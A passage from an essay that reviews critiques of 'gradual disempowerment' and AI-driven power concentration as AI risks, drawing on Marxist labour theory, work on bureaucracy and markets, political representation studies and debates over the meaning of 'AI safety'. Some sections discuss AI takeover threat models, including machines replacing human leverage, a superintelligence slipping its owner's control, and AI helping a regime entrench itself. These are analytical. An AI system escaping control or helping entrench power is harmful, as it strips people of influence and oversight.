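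Noble concluded that machines reflect the ideology and social power of the people who choose the design, although conflict on the shop floor determines how factories use them. In letters to the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and James Fallows questioned how far his findings apply. Kuttner wrote that the kind of large aerospace plant Noble had studied accounted for less than 10% of numerical-control installations, and that the technology increased workers' skill in small workshops. Kuttner ran a tool company and had a business interest in this view, but Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book and admired its history, also doubted that automation almost inevitably deprives workers of skill.

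If Noble is right, efficiency alone does not explain why companies design AI to replace people. That would weaken Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which competition leaves firms little choice. But Noble's case involves a military customer that did not have to make a profit, so it is weaker evidence about companies that would lose business if a rival's machines did the same work for less.

The sociologist Michael Burawoy thought theories of control left out why workers cooperate. An employer who pays for eight hours does not automatically get eight hours of effort. Burawoy spent ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago factory, and *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) tried to explain why people there worked as hard as they did. The operators treated earning a bonus as a game, and promotion rules and grievance procedures gave them a stake in the company. Burawoy said in a Social Science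 Space interview, *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace*, that the issue was not to force people to work hard but "to organize their consent".

Burawoy saw this as a way of getting workers to accept their own exploitation. It also shows that workers benefited from being needed even when nobody was threatening to strike. The company gave its operators rights because it wanted them to work willingly. It would have no such reason to give rights to software that reliably followed instructions.

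### What a strike can stop

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright provided the usual vocabulary for workers' leverage in a 2000 article on class compromise in the *American Journal of Sociology*. He distinguished associational power, which comes from organisations such as unions and political parties, from structural power, which comes from workers' position in the economy. In *Forces of Labor* (2003), Beverly Silver divided structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace power when employers would struggle to replace them, for instance because their skills are scarce or few people are unemployed. They have workplace power when a stoppage by a small group would disrupt much more than their own work.

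Taylor's slide rule and Marx's reserve army mainly reduce marketplace power. Automation can leave workplace power untouched for a long time, or even increase it. If a plant normally produces Q and still produces S during a strike, one simple measure of its workers' leverage is the share of output lost:

L = (Q − S)/Q

Suppose a car plant has ten assembly lines and 1,000 workers, and makes 500 cars a day.

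| State of the plant | Workers | Cars a day during a strike | Share of output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Machines do half the tasks on every line | 500 | 0 | 100% |
| The same, but managers can fill in for most strikers | 500 | 400 | 20% |
| Machines do everything on five of the ten lines | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Machines do everything on all ten lines | 0 | 500 | 0% |

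When machines do half the tasks on every line, every car still needs human work, so the remaining 500 workers can still stop all production. Each striker now accounts for 0.2% of output instead of 0.1%. If pay is unchanged, the wage bill has also halved, so a 20% rise costs the company what a 10% rise did before. The workers who stay may do very well, but the 500 who left have lost all their leverage over the plant.

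The table also shows that leverage can fall long before the last job disappears. Each line the company automates reduces the output it would lose in a strike. If managers fill in for strikers, 500 people may have very little power in a dispute, even if their jobs are secure in normal times.

Marx observes in the *Fragment* that once a company has invested heavily in machinery, any interruption destroys part of its capital, because idle machines lose value without producing anything. This works in strikers' favour. If a factory has £10 million of machines that last ten years, they lose about £2,700 of their value each day they stand idle, on top of the lost sales. Marx's figures in *Capital* suggest how quickly this exposure could grow. Between 1861 and 1868, the number of workers in British cotton factories fell by 11% while spindles rose by 5%, raising the average from 67 spindles per worker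 to 80. Marx presents the figures as evidence of misery, and they were for the people who lost their jobs, but each remaining worker could leave more machinery idle by striking.

Dockworkers are a modern example. Most of their jobs disappeared when shipping containers replaced unloading by hand, but the workers who remain can hold up a whole region's trade, much as coal miners could once cut off a country's main fuel. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a pay rise of roughly 62% over six years. Their union deserves much of the credit, because structural power is of little use to workers who can't act together.

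Workers' leverage therefore may not decline smoothly as machines take over. In some industries, high wages and successful strikes could make workers look as powerful as ever until shortly before they lose all their power. Across a whole economy, the fall would probably be more gradual because plants would finish automating at different times. Powerful workers also give employers a reason to automate the remaining tasks, as Nasmyth did. Ure warned strikers of this, but he also wrote that the factory system would have grown even faster without their strikes.

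### Where Marx and the newer account differ

In Marx's account, capitalists clearly gain. His account is therefore much closer to Hadshar's definition of power concentration than to gradual disempowerment, which might end with only AI systems in control.

The accounts also differ over managers and owners. In Braverman's account, managers acquire the knowledge that workers lose, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect managers, and perhaps shareholders, to lose it in turn. But Marxists have never thought that owners could do as they liked. Braverman writes that national and international competition forces slower companies to keep raising productivity, and Marx described capital as a power that rules over the production process. The idea that a harmful process can continue without anyone planning it is therefore old. This supports the objection that gradual disempowerment is an old problem renamed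 considerably more than the comparison with monopoly does.

It is weaker on whether capital still needs labour, because almost all of these writers assumed that it would need a great deal. The exception is Marx's *Fragment*, and even there a worker is still needed to watch over the machines. The Marxist prediction that workers will eventually take over also depends on capital needing labour, because capitalists bring workers together in factories, where they can organise. Silver found a more modest version of this in the car industry, where companies that moved production away from strong unions faced militant new workforces in Brazil, South Africa and South Korea. A company that moves its work to AI would not create a new workforce that could organise against it.

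### A capitalism without workers

The Marxist work closest to the dependence argument is *Inhuman Power* (Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, 2019), which appeared more than five years before *Gradual Disempowerment*. It considers whether machines with general intelligence could create value by working, which Marx thought only people could do. If machines could, capitalism might carry on without human workers instead of collapsing as the *Fragment* predicts. *Inhuman Power* argues that AI could make humanity obsolete and that only a communist revolution would prevent this.

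The book shows that people outside AI safety had already made much of the argument. But Dyer-Witheford and colleagues treat AI as a new kind of machine that Marx could not have anticipated, and they had to revise one of his central assumptions to account for it. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the dependence argument merely restates Marx. In the DigiLabour interview *Dyer-Witheford*, the first author discusses the group's disagreement with liberals and with "autonomist" Marxists, who stress workers' independence from capital and often take a hopeful view of the *Fragment*.

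The economic historian Aaron Benanav doubts that automation is the main reason workers have lost ground. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he replied to the wider group of writers who expect machines to eliminate jobs, and he blamed weak growth instead. Employment grows at roughly the rate of output growth minus the rate of growth in output per worker:

growth in jobs ≈ growth in output − growth in output per worker

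If output grows by 6% a year and output per worker by 5%, employment grows by about 1%. If output growth drops to 1% and growth in output per worker drops to 3%, employment shrinks by about 2% a year, even though productivity is growing more slowly. Benanav thinks something like this happened in manufacturing from the 1970s, when too many countries had built factories to sell similar goods. Many workers ended up in insecure, badly paid service jobs, and relatively few became permanently unemployed.

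If Benanav is right, workers can lose much of their bargaining power while employers still need them, so a fall in wages or union membership is poor evidence that AI disempowerment has begun. His argument helps less in predicting what much more capable AI would do. AI that took over most work would make output per worker rise extremely fast, and output would have to grow just as fast to keep everyone employed. Such growth might help people with jobs that only humans could do, but it would not create such jobs if AI could do everything.

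### Who "humanity" includes

Marxists can object that the newer account includes too little about ownership and class. Kulveit and colleagues write about humans losing the ability to command resources, but most people already command few resources, while some command a great many. A warehouse worker who loses her job to a machine loses both her income and her leverage, while a shareholder in the same company may grow richer for decades. Saying that "humanity" is losing influence groups them together, although the shareholder profits from the change that harms the worker.

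Marx distinguished machinery from capital and argued that the best use of machines might not be a capitalist one. On this view, warnings about AI focus on the machine when the more important question is who owns it. This criticism is fair while owners remain in control, which could be most of the period that people alive today care about. It applies less to warnings about power concentration, which are explicitly about a small group of people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that owners would eventually lose control too, owners and workers share an interest in preventing that, but owners may not recognise it while their dividends are rising.

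Changing who owns the machines would not necessarily restore workers' leverage. A state that owned every automated factory would need its citizens' labour as little as a private company would, so they would depend on their political rights to influence it. Full automation would also make the Marxist remedy harder to achieve. Workers could hope to take over the factories of Marx's day partly because nobody else could run them. Once production was fully automated, they would still have their numbers, but they could no longer stop it by refusing to work. Anyone who accepts the argument of *Inhuman Power* therefore has a reason to press for a change of ownership while essential tasks still need people.

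## Inequality, bureaucracy and markets: the claim that most people lost control long ago

Marx thought capitalists profited from a process they did not fully control. Some later writers go further and argue that nobody, rich or poor, has controlled modern society since the Industrial Revolution. If they are right, gradual disempowerment happened generations ago and AI would only continue it.

### Markets and bureaucracies as inhuman systems

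The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the Singularity had already happened and was over by the end of 1918. The term, popular in science fiction, refers to a moment when machines cleverer than people change the world beyond prediction. Shalizi found all its supposed signs in the long nineteenth century. Technology grew in ways that even geniuses could not forecast, life and thought changed profoundly, and people created "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing, communication and control". He meant markets and bureaucracies, which in his view keep expanding without regard even for the people who make them up.

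The political scientist Henry Farrell, who often writes with Shalizi, explains how such systems work in *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023). Villagers could deal mostly with people they knew, but a society of millions needs ways to summarise what no single person could know. A carmaker that buys batteries needs to know their price, not how miners extract lithium. A tax office needs to know which category a family belongs to. Votes and opinion polls summarise what people want. Every summary leaves out most of the detail, so a woman can lose her job because prices change, or be put in the wrong official category, without anyone meaning her harm. Farrell thinks modern life would be impossible without these systems, and he doesn't want to abolish them.

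*Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023), an article in *The Economist*, compared markets and bureaucracies to shoggoths, the artificial servants in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebelled against their creators. Some people in the technology industry were already using the shoggoth as a symbol of language models. Farrell and Shalizi replied that people had lived among shoggoths for centuries, "tending to them as though they were our masters" (quoted in *Some Monsters Are Bigger Than Others*, 2023). With two co-authors, they later argued in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) that large AI models belong with markets, bureaucracies and print because they reorganise what people already know, and that it is a mistake to treat the models as intelligent agents. The second claim was easier to defend in March 2025 than it is now,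 when companies sell AI agents that work through long tasks with little supervision.

The comparison is good evidence that people can lose influence without any machine wanting to take it from them. It is a weaker reason to stop worrying about AI, since one upheaval doesn't rule out another. Farrell and Shalizi partly accept this in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), where they describe AI as a further stage of a long industrial revolution and say it may turn out to be very important.

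One of their examples also casts doubt on the idea that nobody is in charge. Traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers would not have to inspect it. The grading system was impersonal, but the owners of grain elevators knew how to profit from it. They bought from farmers and mixed good grain with worse, adding just enough of the good to get the mixture into a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how.

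### Superintelligence as a picture of capitalism

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar argument about corporations in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that a machine clever enough to do this would never ask whether it was a good idea, but then he realised that corporations behave the same way. The people who run them could stop and think, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it. He concluded that technologists who imagine superintelligence are unconsciously imagining "no-holds-barred capitalism", and said he was much more concerned about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon.

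The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that a corporation and a superintelligent AI could both pursue one goal and ignore everything else people value. But he argued that this resemblance is no reason to think the danger from AI is imaginary, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars is no reason to think engineers can never build one. He also pointed out that academics and independent writers had developed the fear before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up.

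Alexander is right about the logic. If corporations already do harm because they pursue profit single-mindedly, that makes it somewhat more plausible that AI systems with badly chosen goals would do harm too. Chiang's essay works better as an argument about priorities, and there he agrees with people who worry about power concentration, except that he thinks the concentration has already happened.

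A blog post called *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* comes closer to the newer warnings. It suggests that pursuing profit may long have been close to improving people's lives without being the same thing, and that the two could diverge once companies can get what they need in other ways. Kulveit and colleagues say much the same about implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to track human interests because humans run them, but differ from the post mainly about the date.

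### A century of warnings about experts and machines

Scholars have been describing a loss of control to experts, managers and machines for over a century. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that a political leader facing trained officials is like an amateur facing experts. Because the officials know the files, even a king or a parliament that gives them orders can end up depending on them.

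In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), James Burnham, an American former Trotskyist, predicted that managers would become the new ruling class. He claimed that whoever controls access to factories and gets the best share of their output is their real owner, whatever the law says. Burnham was not a reliable forecaster, since he also predicted that Germany would win the Second World War, but his definition of ownership is useful for thinking about shareholders whose companies are run by AI systems they can't follow.

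The French thinker Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that even the managers were not in charge. He thought people no longer really chose between methods, because the most efficient one was adopted automatically. Competition has a similar role in Kulveit and colleagues' account.

The political theorist Langdon Winner thought that people do make choices about a technology, but only early on. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* quotes his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, which argues that these choices "tend to become strongly fixed in material equipment, economic investment, and social habit". Winner's example is a tomato harvester developed at the University of California. Only large growers could afford it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, with the loss of some 32,000 jobs.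 Nobody had to intend this result, though a public university had decided to develop the machine.

The legal philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that government by algorithm threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even good ones, if the people affected can't understand them or take part in making them.

These writers' work is strong evidence that the worry is old, but they disagree about who gained the power that other people lost. Weber and Burnham describe small groups, officials and managers respectively, so their accounts resemble power concentration. Ellul's account is much closer to gradual disempowerment. Danaher adds the possibility that nobody can explain a decision, which the earlier writers did not have to consider. An official in Weber's time might refuse to explain a decision, but somebody in the office could usually have done so.

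### Whose preferences become law

The best-known attempt to measure how much influence ordinary people have is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether Americans favoured a particular change in national policy. They estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people richer than 90% of the population, and recorded which major interest groups were for or against the change. Then they checked whether the government adopted it within four years. Their model was roughly:

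chance of adoption = a + b₁ × (average citizens' support) + b₂ × (affluent citizens' support) + b₃ × (interest groups' support)

Each b measures how much a group's support matters when the support of the others stays the same. When Gilens and Page looked at average citizens alone, their support seemed to matter a good deal, with an estimate of 0.64. Once affluent citizens and interest groups were included, that estimate fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate was 0.76 for affluent citizens and 0.56 for interest groups. A change had about an 18% chance of adoption if one affluent person in five favoured it, and about a 45% chance if four in five did.

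Newspapers reported that "Testing Theories of American Politics" had shown America to be an oligarchy, which goes further than the evidence. The paper used the preferences of people at the 90th income percentile to represent those of economic elites, but someone at that level is more likely to be a well-paid lawyer than a billionaire. The preferences of average citizens, economic elites and interest groups together explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

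Average and affluent Americans also usually want the same things. The correlation between the two groups' support for policies was 0.78, where 1 would mean that their support always rose and fell together. This makes it hard to tell whose support affects policy. Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the method can badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. Gilens disputed this the following year in *Simulating Representation*.

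Peter Enns raised a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015). Suppose average citizens support three policies by 70%, 50% and 30%, while the affluent support them by 60%, 40% and 20%. A majority of the affluent opposes the second policy, but both groups rank the three in the same order. A government that listened only to the affluent and adopted their favourite would therefore also adopt the average citizens' favourite. Enns found that even where the two groups' levels of support differ, policy ends up about where it would if politicians listened only to average citizens.

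A later study by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of affluent and middle-income people disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53% of those, and the middle-income group on 47%.

Gilens calls it "democracy by coincidence" when average citizens get what they want mainly because richer people want it too, and the title of his reply to Enns calls this insufficient. His point matters more for the future than for the period he studied. If average citizens depend on this coincidence, they are safe only while the two groups agree. They may agree partly because most people in both groups work for a living. If AI left one group living on dividends and the other on benefits, they would probably disagree much more about taxes. Gilens and Page's finding would then be a reason to worry more about AI, even though it also suggests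 that most people had little influence to lose.

### Systems that run on people

The best reply to the claim that people lost control long ago starts from a point Shalizi himself makes. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, he notes that unlike language models, which only use what people have written, markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings". Those people can refuse an order, leak a document, go on strike, vote or leave. A system can therefore treat people harshly and still depend on them.

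Losing control and no longer being needed are separate events, and the second can be a disaster even for those who already lack control. Working horses are an example. They had no control over the farms and cities where they worked, and many had miserable lives, but their owners had to feed them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. People, unlike horses, can vote and own property, so they should be able to do better.

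The reply is reassuring only if refusals by staff change the outcome. It is hard to say how often they do, because a quiet refusal may leave no record. In October 1973, Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals failed to protect the prosecutor, but they caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon was out of office within a year.

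Protests by Google's employees have had mixed results. In 2018 thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Other companies took over the work. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. Employees can evidently change what one company does when there are enough of them and they are hard to replace, but the customer may hire another company.

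People are also more obedient than the reply suggests. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, 26 of 40 participants gave what they were told were electric shocks up to the maximum level. When two other people in the room, secretly working for Milgram, refused to go on, only 4 of 40 continued to the maximum. Some participants may have guessed that the shocks were fake, so the numbers may not measure obedience exactly. Still, the results suggest that people are much more likely to refuse when others around them do, and somebody supervising a thousand AI systems alone would have nobody to refuse with them.

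Resistance is more reliable when it needs only one person than when it needs everyone. Suppose a ruler needs one willing person for a task and can ask 20 candidates, each of whom has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the ruler will usually find somebody. A leak, however, takes only one person. If 1,000 people know about a crime and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If machines do most of the work and only ten people know, it falls to about 1%. The true figures would be different because real officials influence each other and rulers choose them for loyalty, but AI could make secrets much safer long before it replaced everybody.

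### Control or only friction

People control a system only if they can choose its direction. Staff who delay or weaken an order make some things slower or more expensive, but this doesn't give anyone else a say. Weber thought an individual official had little more power than this. He compared the official to a cog in a machine that normally only the person at the very top can start or stop. He also observed that a well-organised bureaucracy will keep working for an enemy who has occupied the country.

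Friction doesn't always help the public, either. Farrell and Shalizi recall that provincial statistics in Maoist China systematically exaggerated harvests. The central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. People staffed every level of that system, and their exaggerations made the famine worse.

The people who staff a system can therefore usually do little more than slow it down. They come closer to controlling it when many people refuse to cooperate at once, as in a general strike or a mutiny, and rulers who know this could happen may avoid provoking it. The claim that most people lost control long ago is largely right about everyday decisions. But people still have something to lose, because the power to stop a system matters even to those who can't direct it.

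Some people want to remove the friction. Dean Ball, shortly before he joined the Trump administration and became the main drafter of its AI plan, wrote that a chief executive's orders lose some fidelity at every level of a company. He expected that with AI, managers could give orders that up to millions of agents would readily obey. He connected this to the theory that the American president should have absolute command of the powers the Constitution and Congress grant him. Farrell and Shalizi quote the passage in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay and dispute the forecast. They argue that much of an official's work is balancing goals that nobody can measure on one scale and adapting rules to cases their writers had not foreseen. An AI system may not notice that a case is unusual. Junior officials could also learn to feed it documents that make them look good, as Chinese officials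 already manipulate economic statistics.

Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that offices full of AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect. That would disappoint a dictator who wanted perfect obedience, but it would do little to help a citizen who had been refused a benefit. Neither she nor the minister could direct the office, and there would be fewer people inside it who might take her side.

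## The dilution objection: power concentration as ordinary politics

The critics so far have mostly argued about whether the danger is new. The dilution objection is that the danger doesn't belong among catastrophic AI risks even if it is new. This objection combines several claims, any of which could be true without the others. One is that the word "safety" loses its meaning once it covers politics. Another is that money and attention will shift away from work on misalignment. Some people also fear that the field will become partisan, and some think that concentrated power, however bad, falls short of a catastrophe.

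### Who has made the objection

In the Semafor article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) collected several complaints about dilution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than a decade that AI could kill everyone, said that people need one name for preventing that and another for getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans. He also guessed that researchers who study bias were broadening the terms to "kill anti-extinction efforts". Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, asked people to name exactly what worried them, such as deepfakes.

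Neither man was talking about concentrated power. Fair lending is also an easy example to attack, because an unfair loan decision can ruin a family but can't end a civilisation. Anyone who quotes Yudkowsky against the new category has to show that his argument also applies to dictators.

The clearest complaints about raising power in discussions of AI risk predate AI power concentration as a category. In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch recalls telling people, as a graduate student in the early 2010s, that AI might threaten humanity's existence. They would ask whose values a safe AI would serve. The question nearly always led the conversation away from extinction, so he came to distrust people who asked it. By 2015 he had started to think that disputes over control would affect whether humanity survived. When he said so, colleagues reacted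 with the same distrust.

Critch quotes Yudkowsky saying that he had to defend a fragile sense of common purpose whenever some "wise fool" asked "Friendly to who?" ("Friendly" was an earlier word for aligned). According to Critch, influential people in this circle deliberately avoided the subject because they feared provoking companies and governments into fighting over whose values AI would serve. By 2021 companies and governments were competing anyway, and he thought silence no longer achieved anything.

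Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave the most careful version of the objection in a reply to Critch's post. He distinguished between studying how conflict could stop everyone from getting what they want and trying to change who holds power. He had some sympathy with both, but he wanted to keep alignment a separate project. In his experience, arguments about who should hold power derailed conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as discussions of conflict did.

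### What "AI safety" has meant

The complaint about the word assumes that "AI safety" once had a narrow meaning, but *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* gives a different history. David Krueger, who wrote it, fears that AI could cause human extinction. He writes that people who shared this fear adopted the term around 2015, and he thinks they wanted to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems such as self-driving car crashes. This seems to have partly worked. When Krueger joined Britain's AI Safety Institute as a founding research director, his fellow research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher.

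"Existential safety" was an attempt to get the narrow meaning back. In a forum comment, Critch wrote that he had spent about five years urging people to say "AI x-risk" and "AI x-safety", where "x" stands for existential, instead of "long-term" risk and safety. Krueger also disliked "long-term", because it implied that the danger was far off. Other people switched to "alignment", which was the more popular term by 2021. More recently, a researcher assured Krueger that they only did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff".

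Alondra Nelson, who wrote with Seth Lazar about whose terms should define AI safety, told Albergotti that "AI safety" had a broad meaning from the start. She said academics and technology companies' trust-and-safety teams defined it first, and Britain's institute then tried to narrow it. Albergotti remembers a small group who used it for catastrophic risks, but both could be right if they are describing different people.

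*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives a more systematic account. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant a child deliberately and repeatedly attacking a less powerful one. The term then widened horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as online harassment or adults shunning a colleague, and vertically, to milder behaviour such as a single act that nobody meant to be hurtful.

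Fearnley and Habli measure creep in the concept of AI safety against the definition from safety engineering, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. They chose this definition because industrial standards use it, engineers broadly agree on what it means, and AI researchers borrowed many methods from safety engineering. Relative to that definition, AI safety has widened vertically to cover effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, and horizontally to cover systemic injustice and existential risk.

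By this measure, extinction risk is itself an addition, which is somewhat awkward for people who accuse newcomers of diluting the original subject. But engineers have always counted deaths, and Fearnley and Habli call existential risk a different kind of concern largely because it also includes the loss of human agency. A critic could therefore accept their baseline, treat extinction as an extreme case of an old harm, and still leave disempowerment out. Someone who started instead from the small group that Albergotti remembers would put extinction at the centre and treat self-driving cars as the later addition.

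Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether broadening the idea of safety is good or bad overall. They think developers who consider more kinds of harm may notice how those harms interact. A broader idea of safety also forces developers to specify which harms they mean when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. But it has also contributed to feuds between factions, and it makes safety harder to measure. A company could, for example, present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety.

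The word "safety" is not much use in its broadest sense. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit stretched it to "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the American workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions.

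These complaints are fair against an umbrella term but much weaker against a separate entry with its own name. Aguirre wanted people to be precise, and "a small group gaining control over most important decisions" is at least as precise as "misuse". Loose definitions are a bigger problem because they can blur the distinctions between entries. In the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, for example, "power centralization" included increased inequality, although "inequality and unemployment" was a separate item.

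### What alignment research could lose

In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while tens work on each of many other risks. Power concentration is probably one of these smaller fields. In her post introducing the profile, Hadshar called it one of the only write-ups of the overall risk.

Suppose 50 people work on power concentration and 1,000 work on alignment. If 50 people moved from alignment to power concentration, the smaller field would double and alignment would lose 5% of its people. That looks like a reasonable trade unless those 50 were exceptionally good at alignment research or had little to contribute to work on power concentration.

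But the estimate depends on who is counted as working on the problem. Thousands of competition lawyers, political scientists and democracy campaigners already work on concentrated power, so a figure in the tens must exclude them. 80,000 Hours does distinguish today's inequality, which it calls a problem in its own right, from what AI might bring.

The renaming objection therefore also affects this part of the dilution objection. A great many people already work on the old problem of power concentration, so if AI-driven concentration is the same problem, it would be hard to justify taking anyone away from alignment to work on it. But if AI removes a limit that those people take for granted, most of them are working on a different problem.

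Some attention has probably shifted, since 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration above catastrophic AI misuse. But power concentration may also attract people who would never have worked on alignment, such as constitutional lawyers. Christiano's complaint is more serious because the time in a single conversation is harder to expand. If an hour's meeting with a minister turns into an argument about who should control AI, they may never discuss whether anyone can control it.

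Some people who expect misalignment to kill everyone also put it first because they think anyone who built a superintelligence to rule the world would probably lose control of it and die with everybody else. An owner who told it to keep him safe would need it to understand what he meant and care about what he would later regret. Building a system that reliably did both would require solving most of the alignment problem. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would serve one person forever. It applies less to weaker systems, because a government could read everyone's messages and automate much of its police force with AI that fell far short of superintelligence.

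Others deny that the two concerns compete. They think AI ethics and AI safety researchers are both fighting a handful of companies that impose risks on everyone without asking, and that slower research and closer public scrutiny would help both groups. This makes sense for a political campaign, because a law that stopped companies from training larger models would have much the same effect whether its supporters feared extinction or oligarchy. The argument is weaker for research, because a method for finding out whether a model is hiding its goals doesn't stop a president from abusing an obedient one, and some remedies for one danger could make the other worse.

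### Taking sides

Alignment can look like a neutral engineering problem, whereas politicians fight over power. In 2024, someone who had attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told Albergotti that people in the industry were worried about defining "safety" too broadly. If it covered political subjects such as content moderation as well as bioweapons, conservatives might come to see all of it as "woke AI".

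Krueger thinks this has happened. He writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have used the association with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction, though he isn't sure how successful they have been. He adds that this led some people to say "AI security" instead of "AI safety". Britain's AI Safety Institute has also been renamed the AI Security Institute.

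Krueger traces the trouble to early efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in language models. Concentrated power might divide people differently, since the left has long distrusted large corporations and the right has long distrusted large governments. But if researchers warn that a government could use AI to stay in power, that government's supporters may well hear an attack on their side. Warnings that machines could kill everyone don't raise this difficulty, because they accuse nobody in office.

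In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Richard Ngo (2025), who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, argues that AI safety cannot avoid politics. He says people in the field first developed ideas, then built organisations, and now influence governments. He warns that a movement operating at that scale can do enormous harm by mistake. He blames environmentalists for contributing to climate change by blocking nuclear power, and suggests that AI safety advocates could similarly prepare the way for an AI takeover by centralising control over AI. He wants people in the field to study the political forces around them much more seriously.

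His talk also shows how easily this can go wrong. Ngo used a graph on which the American economy grew by 55% between 2000 and 2022 and the European Union's by 35%. A commenter pointed out that the American population had grown by about 20% and the EU's by only about 5%. Growth per person was therefore almost the same:

United States: 1.55 / 1.20 ≈ 1.29

European Union: 1.35 / 1.05 ≈ 1.29

One mistake on a graph doesn't refute the talk, but it is a reason for AI safety researchers to work with economists and political scientists instead of improvising.

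Critch thought that avoiding politics had made the field worse at it. *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, a popular essay on the discussion site LessWrong, warns that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics. Critch counted at least 32 well-rated posts that cite it. He suspected that many readers had avoided politics and were out of practice as a result, although the essay doesn't tell them to avoid it. Christiano replied that people in alignment already thought about conflict far more than most AI researchers did, but avoided taking part in it.

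Partisanship is a problem, and people who write about concentrated power can reduce it by choosing examples that don't all come from one party. But it is a poor reason to leave a danger off a list. Vaccination is a partisan subject in some countries, yet nobody proposes dropping pandemics from lists of catastrophic risks because of it.

### Bad, or catastrophic?

Dictatorships have killed millions of people, but every one so far has either ended or could still end. A critic could reasonably say that this puts them in a different class from extinction.

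Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome alongside extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. They define it as humanity's loss of meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, with no realistic way to regain it. It could happen while people remained alive and even prosperous. A gradual loss of influence counts only if it meets this definition.

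Read literally, this definition might not cover a human dictator, who is part of humanity and would still have plenty of influence. But the reasons for calling the outcome existential seem almost as strong if all but a hundred of eight billion people permanently lose their influence.

"Permanent" is a very demanding condition. If a regime has a constant chance h of falling in any year, its chance of lasting n years is:

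chance of lasting n years = (1 − h)ⁿ

With h at 2%, the regime has about a 13% chance of lasting a century and practically no chance of lasting a thousand years. Halving h to 1% would raise the chance of lasting a century to about 37% but still leave almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI cut h to 0.1%, the chances would be about 90% for a century and 37% for a thousand years. To make a regime close to permanent, AI would have to protect it against nearly everything that has brought down earlier ones, including foreign armies and succession disputes.

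However, a catastrophe doesn't have to be permanent. Lists of catastrophic risks include pandemics that might kill millions of people before the world recovered, and a dictatorship that lasted sixty years could do as much harm. It is therefore hard to defend the claim that concentrated power falls short of catastrophe. It is much more plausible that it falls short of an existential catastrophe, but that depends on how well AI could protect a regime.

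The survey by Saeri and colleagues shows how experts judge the upper end. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, first assuming no extra precautions and then assuming pragmatic ones. The examples of catastrophic harm included "authoritarian lock-in". Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings for each risk ranged from 34 to 163. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds. The averages for five of the 24 risks were:

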